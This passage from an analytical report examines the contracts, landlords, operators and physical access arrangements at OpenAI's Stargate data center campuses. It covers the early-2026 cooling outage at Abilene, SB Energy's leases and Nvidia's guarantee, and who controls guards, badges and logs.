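According to public information, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the joint venture that owns the buildings, and the joint venture pays Lancium for the land. No public document shows a contract between OpenAI and the joint venture. A contract normally gives rights only to the companies that sign it, so if the joint venture let the cooling fail, OpenAI would ordinarily claim against Oracle, and Oracle against the joint venture.

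A large customer does sometimes sign an agreement directly with the landlord, which may let it take over the lease if the tenant stops paying. OpenAI could have such an agreement at Abilene. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe had been discussing the expansion since mid-2025, so OpenAI did have dealings with Crusoe.

Without a direct agreement, OpenAI depends on flow-down clauses, which oblige a company to impose its customer's requirements on its own suppliers. If OpenAI requires background checks for everyone who enters a data hall, Oracle can check its own technicians. But Crusoe's pipefitters may also need to go in, so Oracle has to put the same requirement in its contract with the landlord or with Crusoe. Oracle leased the first buildings in 2024, apparently before it had a direct contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI later asked for something new, Oracle may have had to renegotiate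 with the landlord, who could have refused or charged for the change.

OpenAI would also need audit rights to check that its suppliers keep their promises. These rights may let a customer send inspectors, read maintenance records or see an outside auditor's report. But a right to audit Oracle does not automatically extend to Crusoe. For instance, OpenAI might have the right to see when Oracle replaced a server but not when Crusoe last serviced the pumps.

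A service level agreement with a 99.9% availability guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a three-day outage would reduce that month's availability to 90%. A provider that misses its guarantee usually credits the customer's bill, often up to a cap. Oracle lists failure to meet its service level commitments among the risks to its business.

Oracle could owe OpenAI more for an outage than it can recover from the landlord. If $60 billion a year buys 4.5 gigawatts, Oracle's sales from the 206 megawatts in the first two buildings would be about $7.5 million a day at the same price. The rent on 206 megawatts would be about $2 million a day at the rate in SB Energy's Austin lease. Both prices come from other deals, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that a landlord who waived all the rent during an outage would cover only about a quarter of Oracle's lost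 sales.

Many contracts also contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from an obligation that events outside its control prevent it from meeting. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle sent the notice in September 2026 over energy delays. If a severe freeze damaged cooling equipment at Abilene, the landlord might argue that the freeze was outside its control, and Oracle might reply that cooling equipment in Texas should be able to withstand winter weather.

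The lease, the capacity contract and any agreement on running the buildings are confidential, so outsiders do not know which of these clauses exist at Abilene, how much downtime they allow or whether OpenAI can audit Crusoe.

### The outage of early 2026

Bloomberg reported on 6 March 2026, citing people familiar with the incident, that winter weather had affected some of the liquid cooling machinery at Abilene and that data center buildings had gone offline for days. Bloomberg dated the incident only to "earlier this year". January is the most likely month because it is normally the coldest in Abilene.

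Bloomberg refers to more than one building losing cooling but does not say how many. Crusoe had completed only two by late March, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests that both lost cooling. If so, the outage probably shut down all or nearly all of the capacity OpenAI was then using at the campus.

News sites disagree about whether Oracle's or OpenAI's relationship with Crusoe suffered. Bloomberg wrote that "relations between Oracle and Crusoe have been strained by reliability issues", and Torrence and colleagues repeated this in June. *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, in Tom's Hardware, credits Bloomberg and also describes strain between Oracle and Crusoe. *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, in TechRadar, credits Bloomberg too, but reports that the outage damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. TechRadar cites no separate source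 for its version, which is almost certainly a paraphrasing error.

The mistake matters because the two versions suggest different arrangements between the companies. If the outage had strained relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, OpenAI might have been holding Crusoe to account directly, perhaps under a separate agreement between them. Strain between Oracle and Crusoe fits the chain of contracts better, because a tenant that can't use its buildings would complain to the landlord or the facility operator.

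Bloomberg's version also makes it somewhat more likely that Crusoe runs the cooling, because Oracle would have had less reason to be unhappy with Crusoe if Oracle's own staff had been running the equipment that failed. But Crusoe also designed and built the system, so Oracle could have blamed it for a poor design even if Oracle's technicians ran the pumps. The weather's role suggests that the problem was in outdoor equipment, such as fans and exposed pipes, which is more likely to belong to the landlord than to Oracle.

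Both companies told Bloomberg in March that their relationship remained strong. In June Oracle called Crusoe "a strong and reliable partner", but people familiar with the matter told Torrence and colleagues that Oracle had been reluctant to work with Crusoe beyond the first Stargate site. Companies bound by a long lease have good reason to be polite in public, so their statements are weak evidence of a good relationship. In the statements Bloomberg quotes, neither company disputes the outage.

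OpenAI declined to comment on Bloomberg's March report. It is not publicly known whether Oracle compensated OpenAI for the lost computing time or recovered any money from the landlord.

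## How the roles are divided at later Stargate sites

Oracle is also the middleman at most of the American campuses that followed Abilene. In Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, it reportedly rents the buildings and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI, and it probably does the same in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Saline Township, Michigan. In Milam County, Texas, and Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI rents directly from SB Energy, and Oracle has no announced role.

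In the table, "probably" marks an inference from indirect evidence, and "unknown" means that the evidence is too thin even for a guess.

| Site | Builder | Landlord | Tenant | Facility operator | Compute operator | Chip owner | User | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Probably Vantage | Oracle (reported) | Vantage, with VoltaGrid for power | Probably Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | First building running or close to it |
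| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK and partners | BorderPlex (reported) | Oracle (reported) | Unknown | Probably Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction, with power delays |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Unknown | Probably Oracle | Unknown | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Unknown | Probably Oracle | Unknown | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction |
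| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI | SB Energy | Probably OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI | Under construction; nothing running in mid-November |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI | SB Energy | Probably OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI | In development; first capacity due in 2028 |

### Shackelford County

The Shackelford County campus is about 20 kilometers from the one at Abilene. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists Vantage Data Centers as its developer and operator, and OpenAI as the end customer "via Oracle". Vantage is one of the largest data center operators in North America, whereas Crusoe came to the business from cryptocurrency mining. The lease is not public, but Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* cites an August 2025 Bloomberg report that Oracle would probably rent at least part of the campus.

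Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and projects ten buildings with 140 megawatts of IT capacity (power for the computers alone) each, or 1.4 gigawatts in total. Articles about the campus also give about 2 gigawatts, which includes cooling, and 2.58 gigawatts, which is the capacity of the generators. The campus has no grid connection, so it presumably needs spare generators.

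VoltaGrid, which reportedly helped with the gas generators at Abilene, supplies the power. Oracle (2025) names Vantage and VoltaGrid as development partners in a fact sheet that is marked "Confidential – Oracle Internal" but available on the website of Texas congressman Jodey Arrington.

It is unclear whether VoltaGrid's contract is with Oracle or with Vantage. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that Oracle signs separate contracts for the data center and the power at some of its Stargate sites, which they do not name. Shackelford is a likely candidate because Oracle lists Vantage and VoltaGrid side by side, but the analysts also say VoltaGrid wins orders from developers such as Vantage. If there are two contracts, Oracle could owe rent on a finished building that has no electricity,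 and Vantage would not be at fault.

Estimates of when the first building will start up differ by almost a year. Oracle's fact sheet gives a delivery date in the second half of 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated August 2027, by adding six months for installation and testing to a completion date from a state filing. On 10 September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would "imminently start operations" there.

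The earlier start is more plausible. Oracle says OpenAI's work was running at Abilene less than a year after construction began there, and crews started clearing land in Shackelford County in August 2025. Epoch AI's date is also for a fully operational building, and some of the servers could start months earlier.

Oracle expects more than 1,600 permanent jobs at the site. If Vantage runs the cooling, VoltaGrid the engines and Oracle the servers, those jobs will be split among at least three employers.

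### Doña Ana County

Several companies are on the landlord's side at the New Mexico campus, known as Project Jupiter. Oracle's fact sheet names STACK Infrastructure and Orion Digital Infrastructure as development partners. Cleanview names STACK and BorderPlex Digital Assets, and reports that Oracle will lease the buildings from BorderPlex for 18 years. Orion's exact role is unclear. Bisnow reported in September 2025 that Oracle and OpenAI would together "lease and operate" the campus, but Cleanview's more specific account names only Oracle as the tenant.

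The county may also be the project's nominal owner. According to Oracle's fact sheet, county commissioners approved an industrial revenue bond, and the project will make $360 million in payments in lieu of taxes. Under such a bond, a New Mexico county normally takes legal title to a project and leases it back to the company, which pays less property tax as a result. The county does not normally help run the project.

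Oracle has changed its plans for the power supply. The fact sheet describes gas turbines from Siemens and GE, but Holbrook and colleagues report that permit delays forced an "emergency" switch to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Pipeline delays have also affected the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), updated in July, still projected 1,750 megawatts of IT capacity by the end of 2028, while Holbrook and colleagues put it at 1,300.

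In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of a New Mexico data center, presumably this one. Oracle may have wanted to postpone its rent, which would make sense if it had contracted for the building and the power separately.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the Shackelford and New Mexico campuses account for over $150 billion of OpenAI's contracted spending with Oracle, about half of the reported $300 billion total. That spending depends on two campuses that have to generate their own electricity.

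### Wisconsin and Michigan

Little is public about the Wisconsin and Michigan campuses beyond who is building them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) names Vantage as the developer in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, and Related Digital in Saline Township, southwest of Detroit. Epoch AI projects that total power, including cooling, will reach 1.3 gigawatts in Wisconsin and 1.4 in Michigan by the end of 2028. Satellite images from early 2026 showed foundation work at both sites.

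Based on company announcements from 2025, Epoch AI expects Oracle to own the hardware at both the Wisconsin and Michigan sites. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists Oracle as a partner in Wisconsin. A company that owns the servers in a rented building is usually the tenant, and Oracle runs its own servers at Abilene, so it probably rents the buildings and runs the servers at these sites too. Vantage is the most likely operator of the Wisconsin buildings. There is less evidence about who will operate the Michigan buildings.

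Both campuses will draw their power from the grid, so they should not need a company like VoltaGrid to run a large power plant on site. In Michigan, the local utility, DTE Energy, will supply all of the power.

### Milam County

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists an OpenAI contact as the tenant of the first building in Milam County. The owner is Milam County Data Center LLC, evidently an SB Energy subsidiary. According to the same record, the tenant is not paying for construction. By contrast, OpenAI does not appear in the Texas tax register's entries for Abilene.

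OpenAI also has more influence over the building than it had at Abilene, which Crusoe designed. When OpenAI (2026) announced the lease in January, it described a "non-exclusive preferred partnership" in which SB Energy builds to OpenAI's data center design. Whoever designs a data center has a large say in where the doors, loading docks and staff areas go. Because the partnership is non-exclusive, OpenAI can work with other developers and SB Energy can build for other customers.

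The lease is for 1.2 gigawatts, but Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of SB Energy's stock-market filing, gives the site's IT capacity as 753 megawatts. The larger number probably includes cooling, but the gap is wide for cooling alone, so part of it may be spare power.

Construction in Milam County began in October 2025, and the state record gives a planned completion date of 15 October 2026 for the first building. According to Quartr's summary, dated 19 November, SB Energy still had no data center in operation. The building could be late, or finished and waiting for servers. SB Energy expects its first data center revenue from Cosmos, the SoftBank-leased project in Austin, so OpenAI may not start paying rent in Milam County until 2027.

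### PORTS-Pike

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity at the Ohio campus, PORTS-Pike, more than ten times as much as in Milam County (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will "build, own, and operate the data center", and OpenAI "will be the customer". The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and the rest in stages until 2032.

OpenAI will pay only for completed capacity as it becomes available, so SB Energy and its lenders carry most of the cost of a delay. SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*, another automated summary and therefore weak evidence, reports 17 separate lease agreements. They would average about 470 megawatts each, and separate leases would be a practical way to start the rent in stages.

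SB Energy does not expect to own or operate the $33 billion gas plant on the site. Deutscher describes the plant as SB Energy's, but the company's filing, quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), attributes it to "an affiliate of SoftBank that is not our subsidiary". Latitude Media reports that the US government will own it. SB Energy would then be responsible for cooling and power inside the campus but would depend on a plant it does not control.

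The campus's first 800 megawatts can largely use the existing grid, but anything beyond that needs new generation. The full plan is for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power, only part of which is close to construction. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes an initial plant of up to 2 gigawatts, on which work should begin in early 2027.

The data center buildings also need permits. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* records an application to the US Army Corps of Engineers on 27 May 2026. Key federal reviews are scheduled to end in late December. In July, Ohio's environmental agency found a related water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information.

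### SoftBank becomes a landlord

In January 2025, SoftBank was responsible for raising money for the Stargate joint venture. It still helps finance the work, but through SB Energy it now also controls a company that will own buildings and rent them to OpenAI for decades. This will give SoftBank a landlord's rights, and SB Energy's staff will be on site every day.

SoftBank is also a tenant. Its affiliate is renting Cosmos, so SoftBank companies are on both sides of that lease. The filing text that Haaland quotes lists SoftBank as the customer there and OpenAI as the customer only at Milam County and PORTS-Pike, so SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) is mistaken in counting Cosmos among three campuses for OpenAI.

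OpenAI leases the Milam County site from SB Energy, which shortens the chain of contracts and lets OpenAI take a cooling failure straight to its landlord. The prospectus text in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* mentions service level agreements, so OpenAI probably has a contract for the building's operation as well as for the space. The guaranteed service levels and the penalties for missing them are not public.

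### OpenAI's stake in its landlord

OpenAI and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026. OpenAI also received warrants, which let it buy shares later at a set price. According to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026), the warrants were part of a package that SB Energy offered to win OpenAI as the anchor tenant in Milam County. They were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them and $5.5 billion at the end of June.

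SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent and will subtract their cost from its lease revenue over the term. If OpenAI paid as much per megawatt in Milam County as SoftBank's affiliate will pay at Cosmos, its rent would be about $2.5 billion a year, and the $3.6 billion discount would equal about 17 months' rent.

OpenAI gains from low rent and strict service terms as SB Energy's tenant, but as a shareholder it also gains when SB Energy is profitable. Its interest as a tenant should be much stronger because the leases involve far more money than its shareholding. Latitude Media reports that data centers account for $430 billion of SB Energy's $439 billion backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn. The Cosmos lease makes up only $2.5 billion of the data center total, and OpenAI accounts for the rest, about 97% of the whole backlog. SB Energy describes itself in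 its prospectus as "substantially dependent on OpenAI".

SB Energy's dependence on OpenAI probably gives OpenAI more influence than its shares do. A minority shareholder has no right to enter a data hall or choose the cooling contractor, and SoftBank controls SB Energy. But SB Energy would struggle without OpenAI, whereas Oracle has many other cloud customers. OpenAI also depends on SB Energy, because 8 gigawatts would be hard to find elsewhere at short notice.

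SB Energy also agreed to become "a major customer" of OpenAI, using its models and giving ChatGPT to employees. SB Energy has 223 employees, so it is unlikely to spend much compared with the rent OpenAI pays it.

### A landlord with no working data center

SoftBank founded SB Energy in 2019 to develop renewable energy. The company moved into data centers in 2025 by buying Studio 151, which builds and operates them. In June 2026, its operating assets were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar farms and batteries. It filed to go public around 1 September 2026, writing in the filing that "No data center capacity is currently in operation," as quoted by Latitude Media.

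Studio 151's staff may well have run data centers before, but SB Energy has no track record of its own in operating them. Its prospectus says that it develops and constructs data centers and "plan[s] to operate" them. It will also have to grow very quickly. OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term operating jobs at PORTS-Pike, more than ten times SB Energy's workforce, though some of those people will work for OpenAI or for contractors, and the hiring can be spread over several years.

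SB Energy's share sale had apparently not happened by early December 2026. The company had not set a price or a number of shares when it filed, but news reports put the target at $5 billion to $7 billion, at a valuation of about $50 billion. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that the sale might be delayed until 2027. Quartr's November summary still describes the company as private but includes results up to the end of September, so SB Energy was evidently keeping its paperwork current.

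SB Energy's accounts suggest that its estimated value fell over the summer. OpenAI's warrants gained $1.9 billion in value in the first half of the year, but Quartr puts SB Energy's loss from revaluing warrants at only $1.2 billion for the first nine months. The warrants probably lost value in the third quarter, which may be one reason for SB Energy to delay pricing its shares. A delay also affects OpenAI directly because the pricing would unlock some of its warrants.

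### What Nvidia guarantees

Nvidia supports PORTS-Pike financially by investing in SB Energy and by guaranteeing part of the campus's value in case OpenAI stops paying.

Nvidia's investment is $3 billion, according to Quartr's summary. Half is for shares that Nvidia will buy when the company goes public, and the other half is a prepaid contract for shares. w.media reports that the shares bought at the listing carry no votes, so they would not help Nvidia control the landlord.

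Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts. It applies if OpenAI misses required lease payments or becomes insolvent and defaults, according to Data Center Frontier, which draws on Nvidia's securities filing. SB Energy would then look for a new tenant or a buyer. If the guaranteed minimum for a building were $10 billion and a new lease brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the other $3 billion. Its total payments cannot exceed $105 billion.

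That cap is higher than the cost of construction. SB Energy expects to spend about $173 billion on 8.8 gigawatts of data centers, or about $84 billion for every 4.25 gigawatts. The guarantee could therefore protect lenders even if the buildings were almost worthless without OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reports that the guarantee also supports certain lease and power payments, which may explain the difference.

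OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays under the guarantee. That promise is useful if OpenAI misses payments for a time, but it would be worth much less if OpenAI were insolvent, which is one of the cases the guarantee is meant to cover. In July, Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day as investors reacted to reports that the guarantee could be $250 billion.

Nvidia has guaranteed only part of the 8 gigawatts OpenAI is leasing, which makes the rest of the lease less secure. Nvidia can choose to guarantee the remaining capacity later. If it declines, SiliconANGLE reports, OpenAI has to find another guarantor.

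OpenAI holds the lease, according to NVIDIA (2026), although the announcement's statement that the deal "secured land, power and shell" for Nvidia's own computers could suggest that Nvidia is the tenant. In return for its support, Nvidia gets a campus that will use only its computing equipment. Nvidia could become the tenant if OpenAI defaulted, because one of its options is to take over the lease.

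### Who will run the servers

No company has clearly announced who will install and repair the servers in Milam County or at PORTS-Pike. OpenAI is the most likely candidate at both sites.

SB Energy's promise to "operate" the sites probably means running the buildings, not the servers. The best evidence is Quartr's description of the division of work. SB Energy delivers everything "through the rack", which presumably means the building, power, cooling and racks, and "customers provide servers and semiconductors". A landlord that does not supply the servers is unlikely to run them. This fits the Financial Times report that OpenAI would operate the Texas data center that SoftBank owned.

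OpenAI also appears to have some of the necessary people, since its job advertisement for a delivery lead mentions in-house teams. In its August announcement, OpenAI describes working with Nvidia on "design, testing, and commissioning" at PORTS-Pike. The announcements for the two sites do not mention Oracle or any other cloud company as an operator.

On the other hand, OpenAI has long relied on Microsoft and then Oracle to run its servers, and it isn't known to have much experience running them on this scale. It could hire a cloud company to run the machines, or contractors to replace parts under its supervision. Nvidia's engineers could also do some of the early work. The first equipment at PORTS-Pike is more than a year away, so OpenAI may not have decided yet.

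If OpenAI does run the servers, the technicians who open them will work for OpenAI or contractors it chooses, and Oracle's staff will no longer operate the machines that hold OpenAI's model weights. SB Energy's technicians may still need to enter the data halls, because the cooling and power systems they maintain extend to the racks.

It is less clear who will own the chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own the hardware in Milam County, but it based this on announcements from 2025, before OpenAI signed the lease. According to Quartr's newer summary, the customer provides the servers, though it might not own them. Oracle's chips for Abilene, also a 1.2-gigawatt campus, reportedly cost about $40 billion, far more than OpenAI has been spending on equipment. OpenAI would need to either raise a great deal of money to buy the chips for Milam County or rent them from a company that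 could afford them, possibly SoftBank.

### Lordstown and Abu Dhabi

OpenAI's list of new sites in September 2025 included Lordstown, Ohio, a separate site from PORTS-Pike. The Lordstown site has become mainly a factory. Epoch AI describes a joint venture there between SoftBank and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn to make AI servers and data center equipment. Satellite images from February 2026 showed some cleared land but no large data center under construction. Epoch AI expects any data center there to have at most 0.3 gigawatts of capacity. The town of Lordstown has since banned future data centers, which makes an expansion unlikely.

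Stargate also has a campus in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE. In May 2025, the partners jointly announced that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. They planned one gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts in 2026. "Operating" most likely means running the computers, as it often does in these announcements, but it is unclear how OpenAI and Oracle would divide that work. The campus is under Emirati law, so a dispute over who may enter the buildings could involve a foreign government as well as the companies.

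## Who controls physical access

The Texas tax register lists both Oracle and Lancium as controlling access at Abilene. Both entries can be right, because controlling access involves several jobs and a campus has more than one entrance.

### Five powers and four boundaries

Suppose a pipefitter has to work in an Abilene data hall. A company requires him to pass a background check, and the same company or another puts his name on the access list for that day. A guard checks his badge, and a computer records when he enters. If there is a fire, firefighters will go in without being on the list.

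The example involves five powers: setting the rules, approving who may enter, staffing the doors, keeping the logs, and entering without asking first in an emergency. Each power can belong to a different company, and that company can vary from one boundary to another. A Stargate site has four main boundaries: the campus gate, the building, the data hall and the rack (the cabinet that holds the servers).

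A company that controls only the campus gate can keep Oracle's technicians out, but it cannot let its own guests into a data hall. The security of model weights depends most on who approves access to the data halls and racks.

The table gives the most likely holders of each power at a finished Abilene building.

| Power | Campus gate | Building | Data hall | Rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Probably Lancium and Crusoe | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle, perhaps to OpenAI's standards |
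| Approving names | Unknown | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle |
| Staffing the doors | Unknown | Contract guards, probably under Oracle | Contract guards or electronic locks, probably under Oracle | Usually a lock and cameras |
| Keeping the logs | Unknown | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle |
| Entering in an emergency | Firefighters and police | Firefighters and police; perhaps the landlord | Firefighters and police; perhaps Crusoe's repair crews | Probably Oracle |

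### Oracle's guards and locks

Oracle was recruiting security staff for Abilene by November 2024, two months before Stargate's announcement. Oracle's *Security Manager, Data Center Security Operations* describes a manager who would work on site five days a week and oversee contracted guards. Oracle's *Security Manager, Data Center Physical Security Systems* (2024) describes another manager, who would lead a team in Abilene to maintain and repair the security equipment. At the time, Oracle expected to supply the computing to Microsoft, so its security role probably came with the lease rather than from a request by OpenAI.

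In 2025 Oracle also advertised for a director of data center security systems at Abilene. That year it advertised for a *Head of Data Center Physical Security Operations*, a job that covers guards, investigations and work with outside auditors. In May 2026 it advertised for someone to run a security operations center, the room where staff watch alarms and cameras, for several campuses.

A job advertisement shows what an employer wanted someone to do at a certain place and time, but not that the employer filled the job or that its lease gives it the powers described. The wording may also be standard text. Oracle's advertisement for a *Principal Security Operations Manager* at the Shackelford County site has a new title, but its text still refers to a "Head of Data Center Physical Security Operations". Oracle evidently copied most of it from the Abilene version.

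Oracle posted at least five security job advertisements for Abilene in about 18 months, which is fairly strong evidence that it controls at least some of the guards there. Some of the advertisements may be repeat attempts to fill one job, but Oracle would have little reason to keep looking for people to oversee guards if the landlord controlled all of them. The guards work for a contractor that Oracle does not name.

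Oracle's published rules also suggest that it controls physical access. Oracle tells all its cloud customers that it is "solely responsible" for the physical security of its cloud regions, though OpenAI's contract may differ. Oracle's *Physical and Environmental Security* requires visitors to Oracle facilities to register and have an Oracle escort, and requires Oracle's security staff to authorize any repair to barriers or entry controls. For data centers that suppliers run, Oracle relies partly on reports by the suppliers' outside auditors. Abilene doesn't fit either category exactly, because Oracle occupies the buildings but does not own them. Since Oracle has tried to hire its own security managers there, it probably applies something close to the stricter rules for its own facilities.

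Oracle's *Security* page sets requirements for buildings that house its equipment. It calls for at least three security layers, preferably with both a badge and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, at the entrance to Oracle's space. Guards should reach an alarm within 15 minutes and have no other duties. Oracle seems to have written the page for customers who host its cloud in their own buildings, so the details may differ at Abilene. But *Data Center Technician 2*, an advertisement for a job at Abilene, probably with Oracle, requires applicants to consent to biometric access control.

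The company that runs the servers may not control physical access to them. Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Build Readiness* makes the customer responsible for physical security when Oracle runs a cloud on the customer's premises. Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security* requires that customer to log visitors and review who has access. OpenAI could make a similar arrangement at a site it leases itself if it hired a cloud company to run the servers there.

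### Crusoe, Lancium and the local police

There is less evidence about access on the landlord's side. Lancium's entry in the tax register suggests that Lancium controls the campus roads or gates, but not the data halls. Crusoe's *Workplace Site Lead* describes an employee at Abilene who coordinates vendors and manages visits by executives, though those visitors might not go beyond Crusoe's offices.

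A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record for the construction of Building 7 includes a guard house of about 300 square feet and shows that the tenant did not fund the work, so the landlord's side probably paid for it. Guards employed by Oracle, the tenant, could still work there.

Police and ambulance crews have entered the campus repeatedly. In *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, an investigation for TIME, Chow (2026) found county sheriff's records of 14 emergency calls from the site since December 2024. The Abilene police and the sheriff's office both had records of the response to a worker's death there in October 2025. Chow does not report who met the crews at the gate. He also reports no intrusions, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, since an article about worker safety might leave them out.

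It is not publicly known whether Oracle or Crusoe has agreed with the police on how officers would enter a data hall. Goldenberg (2026) argued in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need "a seat at the table" and the industry's help with planning and training. Without that help, a deputy responding to a break-in may not know which doors lead to the servers or which company's guard can open them.

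### Oracle's statement on construction safety

Oracle defended the site's safety record on 25 June 2026, the day Chow's article came out. In the company's statement, Souders said the rate of recordable incidents was about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark. Crusoe and DPR Construction, a lead contractor, gave Chow the same figure. Oracle declined to give Chow the data behind the figure.

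Souders wrote in the statement that Oracle does not permit unlicensed people to do electrical work that requires a license, and that construction employers must check that their workers can legally work in the United States. Oracle thus claims some power to set rules during construction at a site it rents. These rules about who may work at the site are the statement's closest evidence on physical access, as it does not mention guards, badges or gates.

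Other companies seem to apply those rules. Souders credited Oracle's partners with more than 14,000 safety inspections and cited "site safety leadership" for conditions on the ground. Chow describes a "complicated web of contractors and subcontractors" that spreads responsibility for safety down the chain, and reports that the site's managers keep running logs of incidents.

One electrician told Chow that some workers at the site were undocumented. Crusoe replied that it hires only people authorized to work in the country, but that may not cover people its subcontractors hire. If the unproven allegation is true, it would weaken access control, because a background check reveals little about someone working under a false name.

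### What OpenAI wants to control

OpenAI has advertised mainly for people who set security rules and check that others follow them. The *Data Center Physical Security Manager*, whose listing is now closed, would be the main contact for physical security during construction and operation. The *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* would write security procedures, train on-site teams and carry out regular audits. The *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* would set standards for access control and cameras across "diverse infrastructure deployment models".

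That last phrase probably covers both sites like Abilene, where Oracle is the tenant, and sites that OpenAI leases itself. None of the three advertisements names a campus. The jobs are remote or in an office, and two involve traveling about a quarter of the time, so these employees are unlikely to check badges at the doors.

At Abilene, OpenAI presumably needs Oracle's agreement to apply its standards. If OpenAI wanted two people present whenever anyone opens a rack, Oracle might agree because OpenAI is such a large customer, but Oracle would still have to schedule the second technician. If the contract allows audits, OpenAI could later use one to check whether Oracle had done so.

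### A cooling unit fails at two in the morning

A failed cooling unit shows how the powers fit together, because someone has to enter a room full of running servers at short notice. In the steps below, "documented" means that a company has described the arrangement in an advertisement or a published rule, which is weaker than a contract. At Abilene, the likely sequence is:

1. The alarm reaches Crusoe. Crusoe's *Senior Manager, Facilities Remote Operations Center* (2026) describes a center in Dallas that monitors cooling, power and fire systems around the clock, and cites Abilene as an example of the campuses Crusoe operates. (Documented, though Crusoe does not specify which alarms come from Abilene.) Oracle's staff would also see the servers getting hotter. (Usual practice.)
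2. Dallas alerts the staff on site, including Oracle's facility manager. Oracle's *Sr Critical Facility Manager* describes a "site escalation lead" at Abilene who deals with the landlord and outside operators. (Documented.)
3. A technician comes from the outside company that runs the cooling. Oracle's advertisement refers to equipment "operated by third parties" under a triple-net lease. (Documented.) The company is probably Crusoe or one of its contractors, but Oracle does not name it.
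4. The technician reaches the data hall. A visitor would need an escort from Oracle under its general rules. (Documented.) A Crusoe technician who works there every week may have a badge and need no escort. (Unknown.)
5. Oracle slows or shuts down the affected servers, and OpenAI moves its work to other machines. (Usual practice.)
6. Several systems record the visit. Oracle keeps door logs and video, and Crusoe's center writes up the incident. Oracle's *Senior Critical Facilities Manager (Abilene, TX)* leads a team that supports work orders and keeps the site's records ready for auditors. (Documented.) Whether OpenAI receives copies is unknown.

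Oracle wanted a manager who could "hold vendors accountable without direct authority", which makes it more likely that Crusoe runs the cooling at Abilene. That would be an odd requirement if the cooling technicians worked for Oracle.

The last step has a weakness, because Oracle generally keeps door logs and video for 30 to 90 days, depending on the site and local law. If OpenAI learned six months later that someone had copied its model weights that night, the video might no longer exist. The record of the pump repair would probably survive, but it wouldn't show which racks the technician had stood beside.

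At a site leased directly from SB Energy, the same failure would involve fewer companies. No SB Energy data center was running in mid-November 2026, so this is a forecast. SB Energy has announced that it will operate the buildings (documented), so its staff or a contractor would normally receive the alarm and send the technician (usual practice). As the tenant, OpenAI would normally set the rules for the data halls and approve the technician's name (usual practice). The guards' employer is unknown. If OpenAI runs the servers itself, the escort might be one of its own technicians.

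OpenAI might also see the visit as it happened, because its regional lead would manage software that combines alarms, door records and video in real time. OpenAI has not announced where it will use that software. At Abilene, OpenAI would probably have to ask Oracle for the same information.

### Four harder cases

Abilene was a construction site for most of its first two years of work, unlike the finished building on a quiet campus in the example of the failed cooling unit. In a September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle reported more than 6,400 construction workers there (Oracle, 2025). It later reported a total of nearly 20 million worker hours over two years, equivalent to about 3,800 people working 50 hours a week throughout. From September 2025 on, some of the construction workers were working near live data halls.

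On such a campus, a contractor controls who enters a building during construction, and Oracle takes over at some point before the servers start. A worker's badge for Building 7 should then not open Building 1, and it should stop working when his job ends. In its job advertisement *Physical Security Operations Manager* (2026), Oracle acknowledges the danger in this period, when systems are temporary, handoffs are frequent and there are many alarms. It warns that "accountability gaps may persist" without central leadership.

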